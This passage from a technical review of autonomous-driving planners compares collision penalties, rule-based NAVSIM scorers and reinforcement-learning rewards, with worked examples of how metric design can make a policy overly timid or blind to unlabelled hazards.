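| Same, with imitation dropout instead | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 85% |

The altered paths brought the first large gain, without any penalties. Adding the penalties while keeping the imitation loss at full weight then brought no benefit, and the fall from 11 successful passes to 8 could be chance. The penalties seem to have helped only after Bansal and colleagues weakened the imitation loss. They also added two perception tasks with the penalties, so the table does not show the effect of the penalties alone.

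Halving the weight of the imitation loss and removing that loss from half of the examples give the same objective on average, so a perfect optimiser would find the same policy with either. The difference between 11 and 18 successful passes must therefore come from how training proceeded or from chance, and the 20 runs used only four locations.

In two of the runs behind a slow car, the policy trained with imitation dropout grazed the left edge of the road while trying too aggressively to get around the car. It drove better overall than the version trained by imitation alone but had larger waypoint errors on 10,000 logged examples.

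Waymo drove the dropout version in a real minivan on a private test track. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that the model was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### How much should a collision weigh?

The braking scene from earlier sections shows what a collision weight does. Suppose the car passes a parked van at 10 m/s. In a share $p$ of the logs, a child steps out and the driver brakes at 4 m/s². In the rest, the driver doesn't brake. The policy gets no information about what is behind the van, so it has to take the same action every time.

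Over a four-second plan, choosing differently from the driver gives a displacement error of 11.9 m, whichever way round the mistake is. If the policy hits the child, the loss also includes the collision weight $w$. Never braking then has an average loss of $p\,(11.9+w)$, and always braking has $(1-p)\times 11.9$. Braking is the better choice for the policy when

$$p>\frac{11.9}{23.8+w}.$$

| Collision weight | Policy brakes if a child steps out in more than |
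|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of logs |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.12% |

If a child steps out in 5% of the logs, even a penalty weight of 100 never makes the policy brake, because displacement error still outweighs the penalty. Any weight above 214 makes it brake. At 10,000, it stops for every van where the risk of a child stepping out is above about one in 840, so it would hardly move on a street full of parked vans. The example leaves out the sensible compromise of slowing down a little. Like the asymmetric braking loss, the weight only sets how high the risk must be before the policy brakes.

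Published weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. ChauffeurNet averages the overlap across an image of 400 by 400 cells, each 20 cm across. A car covers about 214 of these 160,000 cells, so a complete overlap with another car adds only 0.0013 per time step. A penalty measured in metres could be hundreds of times larger for a near miss. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) gives its collision term a weight of 0.05 and its smoothness term a weight of 0.1 so that they do not overpower imitation. Readers can't tell from those weights how cautious the car will be unless they also know the typical size of each term.

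*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) trains for imitation and safety in separate steps instead of adding the two goals together. After each imitation step, several safety steps move the policy's actions towards the nearest action that a safety filter would accept. In an autonomous racing task, the share of episodes that broke a constraint fell from 15% to 1%, while lap times matched those of plain imitation. A weighted penalty at its best setting led to about six times as many violations. The method takes more computation, and it needs a filter that can find the nearest safe action, which is much harder in city traffic than on a race track.

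### Penalties in later planners

*Interpretable Motion Planner for Urban Driving via Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (2023) draws plans on a grid and measures overlap much as ChauffeurNet does. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, use distances instead, because VAD represents roads and other vehicles as lines and points. They add three penalties:

- The collision penalty applies when another road user is within 1.5 m to the side or 3 m ahead or behind.
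- The boundary penalty applies when a waypoint is within 1 m of the road edge.
- The direction penalty is the angle between the plan and the nearest lane marking.

The positions come from VAD's own predictions, and the penalties exclude anything it detects with less than 50% confidence. If VAD fails to detect a pedestrian during training, a plan that hits that pedestrian gets no collision penalty.

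On nuScenes, in open loop, the penalties had these effects:

| Penalties | Average displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 m | 0.28% |
| Collision only | 0.77 m | 0.26% |
| Direction only | 0.75 m | 0.25% |
| Boundary only | 0.80 m | 0.24% |
| All three | 0.72 m | 0.22% |

The collision penalty reduced collisions least, and the total gain was 0.06 percentage points. The test is also weak, because Li, Yu and colleagues matched the leading planners on it without using camera input.

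VAD's low collision rate on nuScenes did not carry over to closed-loop tests. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated collision rates from published logs of CARLA's 220 Bench2Drive routes. VAD had 10.7 collisions per kilometre, while UniAD, which had a higher collision rate than VAD on nuScenes, had 9.6. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) counted 117 collisions for VAD on 220 routes, or 8.2 per kilometre. Adding a layer that refined VAD's plans during the drive reduced this to 97, or 5.6 per kilometre.

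VAD's collision penalty is based only on the most likely future of each road user, so it leaves out, for example, a 30% chance that an oncoming car will turn across the road. *PPAD* (2023) penalises conflicts with every predicted future, in proportion to its probability. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* compared similar options and found that using only the most likely future gave the lowest displacement error but the highest collision rate.

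Such trade-offs are common. In *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (2022), pure imitation also had the lowest displacement error and the highest collision rate. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* got the best results by ranking plans on collision and off-road terms combined with distance from the human's path. Using only the collision and off-road terms increased displacement error and did not give the lowest collision rate.

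*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) added penalties to DiffusionDrive for leaving the road, getting too close to others and jerky motion. On NAVSIM, plans with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. DriveSafer also checks alternative plans against a map before choosing one, and the published results do not separate the effect of this check from that of the training penalties. The off-road penalty uses a yes-or-no mask, which gives little or no gradient away from the road edge, so the map check may account for much of the improvement.

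### Ranking risks instead of scoring them

A designer who writes a risk score has to decide how much worse one danger is than another, and there is no true value to check the answer against. Tian and colleagues ask only which of two places is riskier. Their system, DRiF, learns a map of risk around the car from pairs of places that simple rules have ranked. The rules put places where the car and another road user would be at the same time first. Next come places where their paths conflict at different times, followed by places that another road user is expected to occupy. The loss for a pair is

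$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma-y_{ij}(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\big),$$

where $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$ are the predicted risks and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if place $i$ is riskier and −1 if it is safer. The loss is zero once the riskier place scores higher by at least $\gamma$.

DRiF still trains its planner by imitation and does not penalise the plan directly. But the planner shares internal features with the risk map, so those features have to represent danger.

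With four frames of input, DRiF had a driving score of 88.8 on Bench2Drive, compared with 85.7 for TransFuser++, the strongest baseline. It collided on 35 of the 220 routes, compared with 50 for TransFuser++. A version that learned absolute risk scores reached only 85.4, so ranking seems to be the useful part. However, repeated CARLA runs can differ by about five points, which is more than DRiF's gain over TransFuser++. With a single frame, DRiF collided on more routes than TransFuser++ (56 compared with 45) and completed fewer successfully.

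Removing the risk map reduced the driving score to 62.4, but this exaggerates the map's value. DRiF drops the usual perception tasks in its second stage of training, so without the risk map the network could learn about other vehicles only from the imitation loss.

### Charging an action for its later cost

Penalties on plans need a list of bad outcomes. If the expert is a program that calculates costs, the loss can use those costs instead. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, train a steering policy to imitate a controller that plans ten steps ahead. They make the controller start with the policy's steering command, let it choose the remaining steps as well as it can, and calculate the extra cost:

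$$\Delta_Q=Q_E\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-Q_E\big(s,a_E\big).$$

Here $a_E$ is the controller's own choice and $Q_E$ is the lowest total cost after a given first action. This exact Q-loss penalizes a steering error more when it is hard to correct later, for example because the steering is already near its limit. When no limit applies and the car's speed is constant, the loss is a fixed multiple of squared steering error, so the two would train the same policy.

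Vu and colleagues tested the policies on a small car driving around an indoor track at 0.15 m/s. The hybrid loss combines imitation, the Q-loss and a term that keeps the steering stable:

| Training | Steering error | Extra cost $\Delta_Q$ | Distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.21° | 0.0216 | 5.65 cm |
| Cloning with DAgger | 1.82° | 0.0097 | 4.66 cm |
| Q-loss | 2.78° | 0.0152 | 5.58 cm |
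| Q-loss with DAgger | 2.61° | 0.0192 | 3.94 cm |
| Hybrid | 2.89° | 0.0350 | 4.30 cm |
| Hybrid with DAgger | 2.31° | 0.0165 | 3.88 cm |

The policy with the smallest steering error also had the lowest extra cost, but it didn't stay closest to the path, so $\Delta_Q$ was no better than steering error at identifying the best driver. The Q-loss alone improved tracking by less than a millimetre, whereas DAgger improved it by 4 to 16 mm. The Q-loss also can't be computed from ordinary human logs, because they don't contain the cost of actions the driver didn't take.

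### Blind spots and visible priorities

Tian and colleagues object that hand-written risk scores depend on coefficients and thresholds that someone has to choose. A penalty can also miss a danger. VAD's boundary penalty measures the distance to the road edge from the car's centre. If a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide is angled 10° towards the edge with its centre 1 m away, its front corner is 33 cm over the edge, but the penalty is zero. *SilentWAM* fixes this by checking all four corners.

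DriveSafer's collision penalty has a similar weakness because it measures the distance between two points. If these are the vehicles' centres, cars in neighbouring lanes are about 3.5 m apart, so the threshold has to be below 3.5 m to allow normal traffic. But a car running into the back of a 12 m bus makes contact when their centres are still 8.25 m apart, so it would hit the bus without any penalty.

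DRiF's ranking labels still come from hand-written rules, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge cover only a few kinds of risk. Jiang and colleagues likewise leave traffic lights and speed limits for future work on VAD.

One argument for adding penalties is that they make it easier to see which errors the loss treats as most serious. A plain displacement loss also weights some errors more than others, but not by design. Nobody chose to penalize slowing from 100 to 70 km/h 21 times as heavily as swerving off the road. An engineer can read a boundary penalty, notice that it ignores the corners and correct it. The imitation loss also gives the policy some guidance in situations that the penalties miss, as long as it keeps a reasonable weight.

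This is a stronger reason to add penalties to the imitation loss than to replace it with them. But the penalty terms alone don't show how the policy will drive, because the effect of each term's weight depends on how often the danger it penalizes appears in the training data. A team should test each penalty with plans that ought to trigger it, such as an angled approach to a kerb or a late stop behind a bus, and check that the loss rises before contact.

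## Training the policy to rank plans by a rule-based driving score

A yes-or-no collision check gives a planner no gradient, so the penalties in the previous section have to change gradually as the plan changes. Another approach keeps the check as it is and trains a network, called a scorer, to predict its result. The policy proposes many plans, the scorer predicts how well each would do under a set of driving rules, and the car follows the plan with the highest predicted score.

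DrivoR, the planner by Kirby and colleagues, is a fairly simple example. For each logged scene, training works like this:

1. The policy proposes 64 four-second plans from four camera images. Best-of-K regression pulls only the closest one towards the human's path.
2. A simulator drives each plan. A controller turns the waypoints into steering and acceleration, and the other road users repeat their logged movements.
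3. A program checks each simulated drive against the rules and gives it six sub-scores: collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel, time to collision, progress and comfort. The program uses a map and the labelled positions of other road users, which the policy never receives.
4. The scorer learns to predict the six sub-scores from the plan's coordinates and the camera features.

The scorer's loss is the cross-entropy

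$$-\sum_c\big[\,y_c\log\hat y_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-\hat y_c)\,\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the sub-score from the simulator and $\hat y_c$ is the prediction. For a yes-or-no rule, the best prediction is the probability that the plan passes. On the road there is no simulator, so the policy combines the predicted sub-scores and picks the plan with the highest total.

### The NAVSIM score

Most of these planners learn the sub-scores of *NAVSIM*, which combines them as

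$$\text{PDMS}=100\times\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover. It cannot exceed 1.
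- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a single failure can wipe out the whole score:

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but slow | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 83 |
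| Fast, but leaves the road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waits behind a cyclist at half speed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 79 |
| Stays parked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 58 |

Displacement error penalized the plan that waits behind the cyclist nearly as much as one that drives into a hazard. Under the rule-based score, the waiting plan loses only 21 points. A plan can also get full marks for passing an obstacle on either side, regardless of which side the human chose.

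Version 2 multiplies by two more terms, for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). It also replaces the comfort term with three others:

$$\text{EPDMS}=100\times\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,(\text{EP}+\text{TTC})+2\,(\text{LK}+\text{HC}+\text{EC})}{16}.$$

LK is lane keeping, HC is comfort given the car's recent motion, and EC is consistency between successive plans. Version 2 filters the sub-scores using the human's drive as a reference before combining them. Its hardest test includes the second stage described earlier, in which the policy plans again from positions off the human's path.

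### When standing still wins

A scorer can only estimate the probability $p$ that a moving plan will avoid a collision. If the plan is otherwise perfect, its predicted score is $100p$. A parked car scores 58, so the policy ranks staying parked above moving whenever $p$ is below 58%. If the moving plan has a progress score of only 0.6, it scores 83 when it avoids a collision, and the threshold rises to 70% (58/83).

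A car that is already moving can score even higher by stopping. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s, it travels 12.5 m before it stops. If the reference planner could have covered 40 m, the progress score is 0.31 and the total score is 71, as long as the stop passes the comfort check.

These thresholds make an uncertain policy too timid, but they are also far too low for safety. A policy that follows the formula would choose a plan with a 40% chance of a collision over staying parked.

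Kirby and colleagues can change the threshold without retraining DrivoR. For version 2, they raise the predicted chance of avoiding a collision to the tenth power, and weight time to collision, progress and comfort by 14, 15 and 2. A parked car then scores 52 (16/31), and an otherwise perfect moving plan scores higher only if its predicted chance of avoiding a collision is above 94%. The resulting policy is safer but makes less progress. However, they tuned these weights on only seven scenes. The power for staying on the road is also higher, at 13, so a given risk of leaving the road lowers the score more than the same risk of a collision.

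In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) encountered the parked-car problem when they removed DrivoR's cameras. One version received only the car's own motion and a route command. The other also received stored camera features from earlier drives at the same place, which describe the road but not the current traffic. On Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill, both versions often selected plans that kept the car parked.

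When Löwens and colleagues then had these two versions choose plans by predicted progress alone, the driving score rose from 0.5 to 11.6 without stored features and from 26.6 to 34.7 with them. The change did not help the version with cameras. The sub-scores in this test came from simpler geometric checks than NAVSIM's, so the threshold may not have been exactly 58%. The likely cause is still the same, because a policy with no view of the traffic can seldom predict with high confidence that moving is safe.

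### How much the sub-scores add to imitation

The idea of proposing plans and scoring them is old, but it had gone out of fashion when Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, used it to win the first NAVSIM challenge, which had 143 teams. Hydra-MDP doesn't generate plans. It chooses from a fixed list of up to 8,192, which Li, Wang and colleagues made by clustering 700,000 logged paths. They ran every plan on the list through the simulator in every training scene, then trained the network to predict the results. It drives the plan with the highest value of

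$$w_1\log S_{\text{im}}+w_2\log\text{NC}+w_3\log\text{DAC}+w_4\log(5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}),$$

where all the terms are predictions and $S_{\text{im}}$ measures how closely the plan resembles human driving. They added the ingredients in stages:

| Training and selection | Staying on the road | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Imitation and sub-scores | 91.7 | 83.0 |
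| Imitation and the overall score | 88.9 | 80.2 |
| Imitation and sub-scores, with tuned weights | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| Same, with progress as an extra sub-score | 96.0 | 86.5 |

Tuning the weights added 2.7 points without changing the training, more than the sub-scores had added with the original weights. The best weights for imitation were between 0.01 and 0.1, while the best $w_4$ was between 1 and 10.

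Training on the overall score gave slightly worse results than imitation alone. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the score's irregular distribution. A plan can score zero for hitting a car or for clipping a kerb, and the network cannot distinguish the two from a single number. Kirby and colleagues found the same pattern in DrivoR, which scored 90.0 on validation scenes when trained on six sub-scores and 88.2 when trained on one overall score.

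DrivoR's gain over imitation looks larger. It scored 80.1 on the validation scenes with one plan and ordinary regression, 87.6 with eight plans and a scorer, and 90.0 with 64 plans and a scorer. Using more than 64 plans did not help. But this comparison changes two things at once, by giving the policy several plans and a scorer to choose between them.

The new scorers that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained for finished planners show the effect of selection alone. With only the planners' own proposals as training data, DiffusionDrive gained 1.2 points and MeanFuser 0.7. These gains are much smaller, partly because both planners already had a way of choosing among their plans. MeanFuser became slightly less safe around other vehicles, as its collision score fell from 98.6 to 98.2 and its time-to-collision score from 95.0 to 93.8. Its total score still rose because it stayed on the road more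 often and made more progress.

A scorer also has to learn sharp boundaries between passing and failing, since two plans a few centimetres apart can get opposite labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore added training plans on both sides of each boundary. They shifted the human's path sideways towards the road edge, or forwards towards the car in front, until it narrowly passed or failed. This raised each planner's score by another 0.2 points.

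### Using high-scoring plans as targets

In DrivoR, the scorer affects which plan the car follows but not which plans the policy proposes. Kirby and colleagues block the scorer's gradient from reaching the part that generates plans, so the proposals still come from imitating one human path per scene. Letting the gradient through lowered the validation score from 90.0 to 86.8.

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, use the rules to create more paths to imitate. Their planner, DriveSTA, starts from the human's path in each training scene and bends it smoothly so that the car ends up further ahead, further back or to one side. They simulate thousands of these variants per scene. About half of the stored variants scored 100 and a third scored zero, so the scorer also has plenty of failures to learn from.

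Up to 32 variants per scene become extra targets. Each must score at least 95, pass every safety check, and differ from the other targets by at least 25 cm on average. Training matches the targets to different proposals, so the policy learns several acceptable ways through the same scene. A second stage then refines all 64 proposals by diffusion and scores them again.

Rao and colleagues did not test a version trained by imitation alone. With the scoring losses held fixed, the extra targets raised the first stage's NAVSIM score from 93.8 to 94.4. The best of the 64 proposals in each scene scored 99.3 on average without the extra targets and 99.8 with them. The policy therefore nearly always had an almost perfect plan available and lost about five points by choosing a different one. For a planner at this level, a better scorer could raise the score much more than better proposals could.

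### Scoring above the recorded human

With extra training scenes from a simulator, the larger version, DriveSTA-Scale, scores 95.6 on NAVSIM. The human drivers' recorded paths score 94.8. These are the sub-scores, along with those of DrivoR when it drives from the stored features of *Driving on Memory*:

| | Recorded human | DriveSTA-Scale | DrivoR from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
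| Staying on the road | 100 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.6 | 91.1 |

DriveSTA-Scale's lead comes from its progress score. It leaves the road in about 110 of the 12,146 test scenes, while the human never does. But the human's perfect safety record is partly a result of how NAVSIM's designers chose the scenes. They removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, and a plan that fails the collision, road or time-to-collision check can score at most 58. Human driving scored about 91 before they removed these scenes and the easy ones.

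The progress score compares the human with a rule-based planner that knows the exact map and the position of every labelled road user. A person may slow down for something missing from the labels, so a low progress score doesn't show that the human drove too slowly. In Rao and colleagues' training scenes, more than 99% of the human paths that scored below 95 lost points only on progress.

A developer can exploit this by training the policy to drive faster. Kirby and colleagues added a second target for each scene by compressing a longer stretch of the human's drive into four seconds. This raised DrivoR's validation score on version 1 from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowered its score on the seven version 2 scenes from 39.4 to 37.8. They suggest that the off-path positions in version 2 call for more cautious driving. DriveSTA's training also includes such a target, with five seconds of driving compressed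 into four.

DriveSTA-Scale's margin over the human is also small, at 0.8 points. Its score of 95.6 comes from one training run and is the best of 17 evaluations on the test scenes. When NAVSIM's designers trained the same version of the planner TransFuser three times, its scores varied by more than this margin, from 83.3 to 84.4.

DrivoR's score of 91.1 from memory raises a more basic doubt, because it is only 2.6 points below its score with cameras. Löwens and colleagues found two main reasons it does so well without seeing the traffic. When it stopped at a red light or a crossing, the car was usually already braking when the plan began, so it only had to continue braking. It also drove slowly where traffic is usually dense, which avoids most collisions over four seconds.

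Memorised test locations are an unlikely explanation. The version 2 score of DrivoR with cameras in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when Pittsburgh was removed from its training data.

Driving from memory worked much worse when the car had to react. On Bench2Drive, DrivoR's driving score was 34.7 from memory and 61.0 with cameras. On the safety tests in RealEngine, a simulator that can insert extra road users into real scenes, it scored 28.1 from memory and 53.8 with cameras.

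Policies with similar high NAVSIM scores can also perform very differently in closed loop. When Rao and colleagues trained it without the simulated scenes, DriveSTA's second stage raised the NAVSIM score only from 94.8 to 95.1, but the HUGSIM score from 36.9 to 44.0. A high NAVSIM score therefore shows that, from a position where a human driver had put the car, a policy can usually choose a four-second plan that passes the checks. It is weak evidence that the policy drives better than that human.

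KE:SAI, which counts NAVSIM among its own work, wrote in September 2026 that a shared test needs rethinking once scores begin to saturate, and that teams now add considerable complexity "even for marginal gains". For example, DriveSTA-Scale's second stage adds 0.2 seconds of computing time per plan and raises the score by 0.46 points.

### What the rules leave out

A policy trained on these sub-scores can learn to take risks that the rules do not cover. Suppose a flock of birds is on the road and the simulator has no label for it. Driving through the flock scores 100 and slowing to half speed scores 79, so the scorer learns to rank the plan that hits the birds higher. NAVSIM's designers acknowledge that its dataset lacks some classes of object. Version 1 of NAVSIM also does not account for traffic lights or stop signs, and version 2 adds only the lights.

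Keeping an imitation term in the final choice can help, because human drivers would have slowed down for the birds. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) includes one beside the rule-based sub-scores, and its planner scores 90.5. Whether the term helps enough depends on the weights. Suppose Hydra-MDP's network rates slowing down as 100 times as human-like as driving through the birds. With $w_1=0.1$ and $w_4=1$, the imitation term gives slowing down an advantage of 0.46 and the progress term gives driving on an advantage of 0.23, so the car slows. With $w_1=0.01$ and $w_4=10$, the imitation advantage falls to 0.05 and the progress advantage rises to 2.3, so the car drives through the birds.

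The formula also handles emergencies poorly. If a lorry blocks the lane and the only escape is across the verge, hitting the lorry and leaving the road both score zero, so the policy has no reason to prefer the verge. Clipping a kerb is also scored as badly as running over a pedestrian. The designers call the formula a starting point and expect that other ways of combining the sub-scores may be necessary. They also report that giving progress, time to collision and comfort equal weights would not have changed the top three places in the 2024 challenge. However, that test did not change the multiplied terms, which produce the zero scores in the lorry example.

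The simulated traffic can make the score too low or too high. If the car edges into a gap that another driver would have opened, the replayed vehicle keeps coming, and the plan can score zero for a collision that would not have happened. If the car brakes sharply and the vehicle behind runs into it, the plan may lose nothing, because NAVSIM does not count such collisions as the car's fault. The designers accept that the scene behind the car therefore has little effect on the score.

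The NAVSIM paper defends replayed traffic as a compromise that allows testing on real camera images without expensive simulation, and it limits each plan to four seconds partly because the traffic is replayed. It also recommends testing in a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA, since the NAVSIM score does not measure how other traffic reacts to the policy or how errors build up. In version 2, the surrounding traffic reacts. KE:SAI's newer challenge uses AlpaSim, where the policy has to keep driving after its first plan.

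## Learning from the outcome of driving by reinforcement

A NAVSIM score covers a single four-second plan, which the policy cannot revise. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps driving in a simulator, its actions affect what it meets next, and a program assigns a reward to what happens. Training maximizes the average total reward, which is the return $J$ that an operator wants, provided the reward measures good driving and the simulator behaves like a real street.

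Most recent driving research uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works roughly like this:

1. The policy drives in many simulated scenes at once. At each step it draws an action at random from its predicted probabilities, so it tries different actions in similar situations.
2. The simulator works out the result, and a program calculates the reward.
3. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward usually follows from each situation.
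4. If an action led to more reward than the estimate, training makes it more likely, and otherwise less likely. PPO limits how far the policy can change in one round.

The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so a yes-or-no collision check can be used without modification. Because the estimate includes all reward received after an action, a crash can lower the probability of an action taken two seconds earlier.

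In the braking scene from earlier sections, imitation made the policy's choice depend on how many drivers braked. With a reward, the choice depends instead on how often there is a hazard and on the penalty for each mistake. If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.05 for a needless stop, braking is the better choice once the risk exceeds about 5% (0.05/1.05). Reinforcement does not solve the problem of hidden causes, because the policy still cannot see a child behind a parked van.

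### Combining reward and imitation

Many developers keep an imitation term. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, write the mixed objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward over the policy's own drives, where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second is the log likelihood of the human's actions in the logs, weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$ the policy learns from reward alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ the objective is close to behaviour cloning.

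Imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. An untrained policy acts at random and crashes almost immediately, so it rarely reaches the situations in which good driving earns a reward. Human data also shows how smoothly people brake and how they choose lanes, so designers don't have to write reward terms for those habits.

The imitation term also limits how much a policy can exploit the simulator's faults. Lu and colleagues kept it partly to stop the policy from straying so far from the log that the replayed vehicles behaved unrealistically.

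In the formula above, the imitation term applies only to logged situations, so elsewhere only the reward guides the policy directly. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a version that applies everywhere. They first clone a small policy $\tau$, the anchor, from human data. They then train a new policy by reinforcement and add the penalty

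$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. The average now runs over situations that the new policy reaches by itself. In situations far from the human data, though, the anchor is only guessing at what a person would do.

### Waymo's test on difficult scenes

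Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving, split into ten-second scenes with replayed traffic. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in each.

The reward consisted of two penalties. One was $\min(d-1,0)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it began at 1 m and reached −1 on contact. The other began when the car was within 1 m of the road edge and reached −2 when the car was 1 m outside it. There was no reward for progress, because the car was supposed to learn to make progress from the human data.

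These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of scenes, averaged over three runs. A failure is a collision or leaving the road:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation in closed loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
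| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, training on the mixed objective led to 38% fewer failures than the best imitation method and 40% fewer than training on reward alone. On all scenes, it did no better than adversarial imitation and the car covered less distance. The mixed objective therefore helped in rare, dangerous situations, which have few examples in the human data. Adding a small reward for progress took the car considerably further with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

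Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the mixed policy and 40 of the adversarial one by cause. Fewer of the mixed policy's failures involved clipping something at the side (8 compared with 16) or leaving the road (2 compared with 8). But in 15 of them, compared with 6 for the adversarial policy, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the log. A real driver might have braked in some of those cases, but in others the car may have done something that nobody behind it would have expected.

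### Reinforcement from camera images

The policies in Waymo's experiment received the positions of roads and vehicles, whereas *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement to train a policy that received camera images. The paper reconstructed three-dimensional scenes from recordings of risky situations in dense traffic, so the simulator could render what the cameras would see wherever the car went.

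The policy first learned from human driving, because reinforcement learning from scratch is unstable. Training then alternated between reinforcement and imitation. The reward had four penalties, for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far away from that path's direction. Any of these events ended the drive, partly because the rendered images become unreliable afterwards.

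The distance penalty uses the nearest point on the human's path, regardless of when the human was there. Unlike displacement error, it doesn't penalize the car for waiting behind a cyclist whom the human overtook. Gao, Chen and colleagues also split the rewards to make learning easier. The penalty for colliding with moving road users trains only the choice of speed, so it doesn't directly teach the car to steer around a moving vehicle. The other three penalties train only the steering.

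In unseen reconstructed scenes, RAD's collision rate was about a third that of policies trained by imitation. RAD was trained in the same kind of reconstruction, with a reward that penalised the collisions measured in the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to the road.

Alpamayo-R1's reinforcement stage uses logged situations instead. The model produces explanations and paths for a recorded scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Like training on a NAVSIM score, this stage doesn't teach the model to recover from its own earlier mistakes, because the reward covers a single planned path. Two parts of the reward concern the explanation, so the total can rise without the driving improving. The reward also includes distance from the human's path, which still penalises sensible departures from the log.

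AlpaGym removes the first of these limits by letting the model keep driving in AlpaSim. But a reinforcement stage does not guarantee better driving than a good imitation recipe, as KE:SAI's result against Alpamayo 1.5 showed.

### A reward for completing the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, left out imitation altogether. Their policy receives a perfect top-down drawing of the scene and earns

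$$r_t = \text{RC}_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T .$$

$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 in normal driving and lower during a minor offence such as speeding. A major infraction ends the drive, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route. The extra penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else.

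Earlier policies in CARLA mostly learned from more detailed rewards. Roach, the best known, earned reward for matching the speed, position and heading that a hand-written planner would choose. This reward gives the policy feedback at every moment, but it encourages the policy to match the planner even when the planner's choices are poor.

With 256 samples in each training batch, the simple reward led to a driving score of 21, compared with 34 for Roach's reward. With 1,024 samples, the simple reward's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large batches reduce the randomness that helps training escape poor solutions. A team with little computing power may therefore do better with a detailed reward like Roach's.

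CaRL's simple reward allowed much larger batches and 300 million samples, which raised its score to 64 on CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km. A policy trained to imitate a rule-based expert scored 62. The expert itself scored 73, but it had an unfair advantage because it had advance information about the kind of emergency on each route. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 90.6 in reactive traffic, eight points more than the best policy trained purely by imitation in that comparison.

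### Self-play without recorded driving

In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the traffic, so the other road users improve along with the ego vehicle. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple's GIGAFLOW trained a policy this way, with up to 150 road users at a time driving on eight synthetic maps. They drove a total of 1.6 billion km, and the training took less than ten days on one eight-GPU machine.

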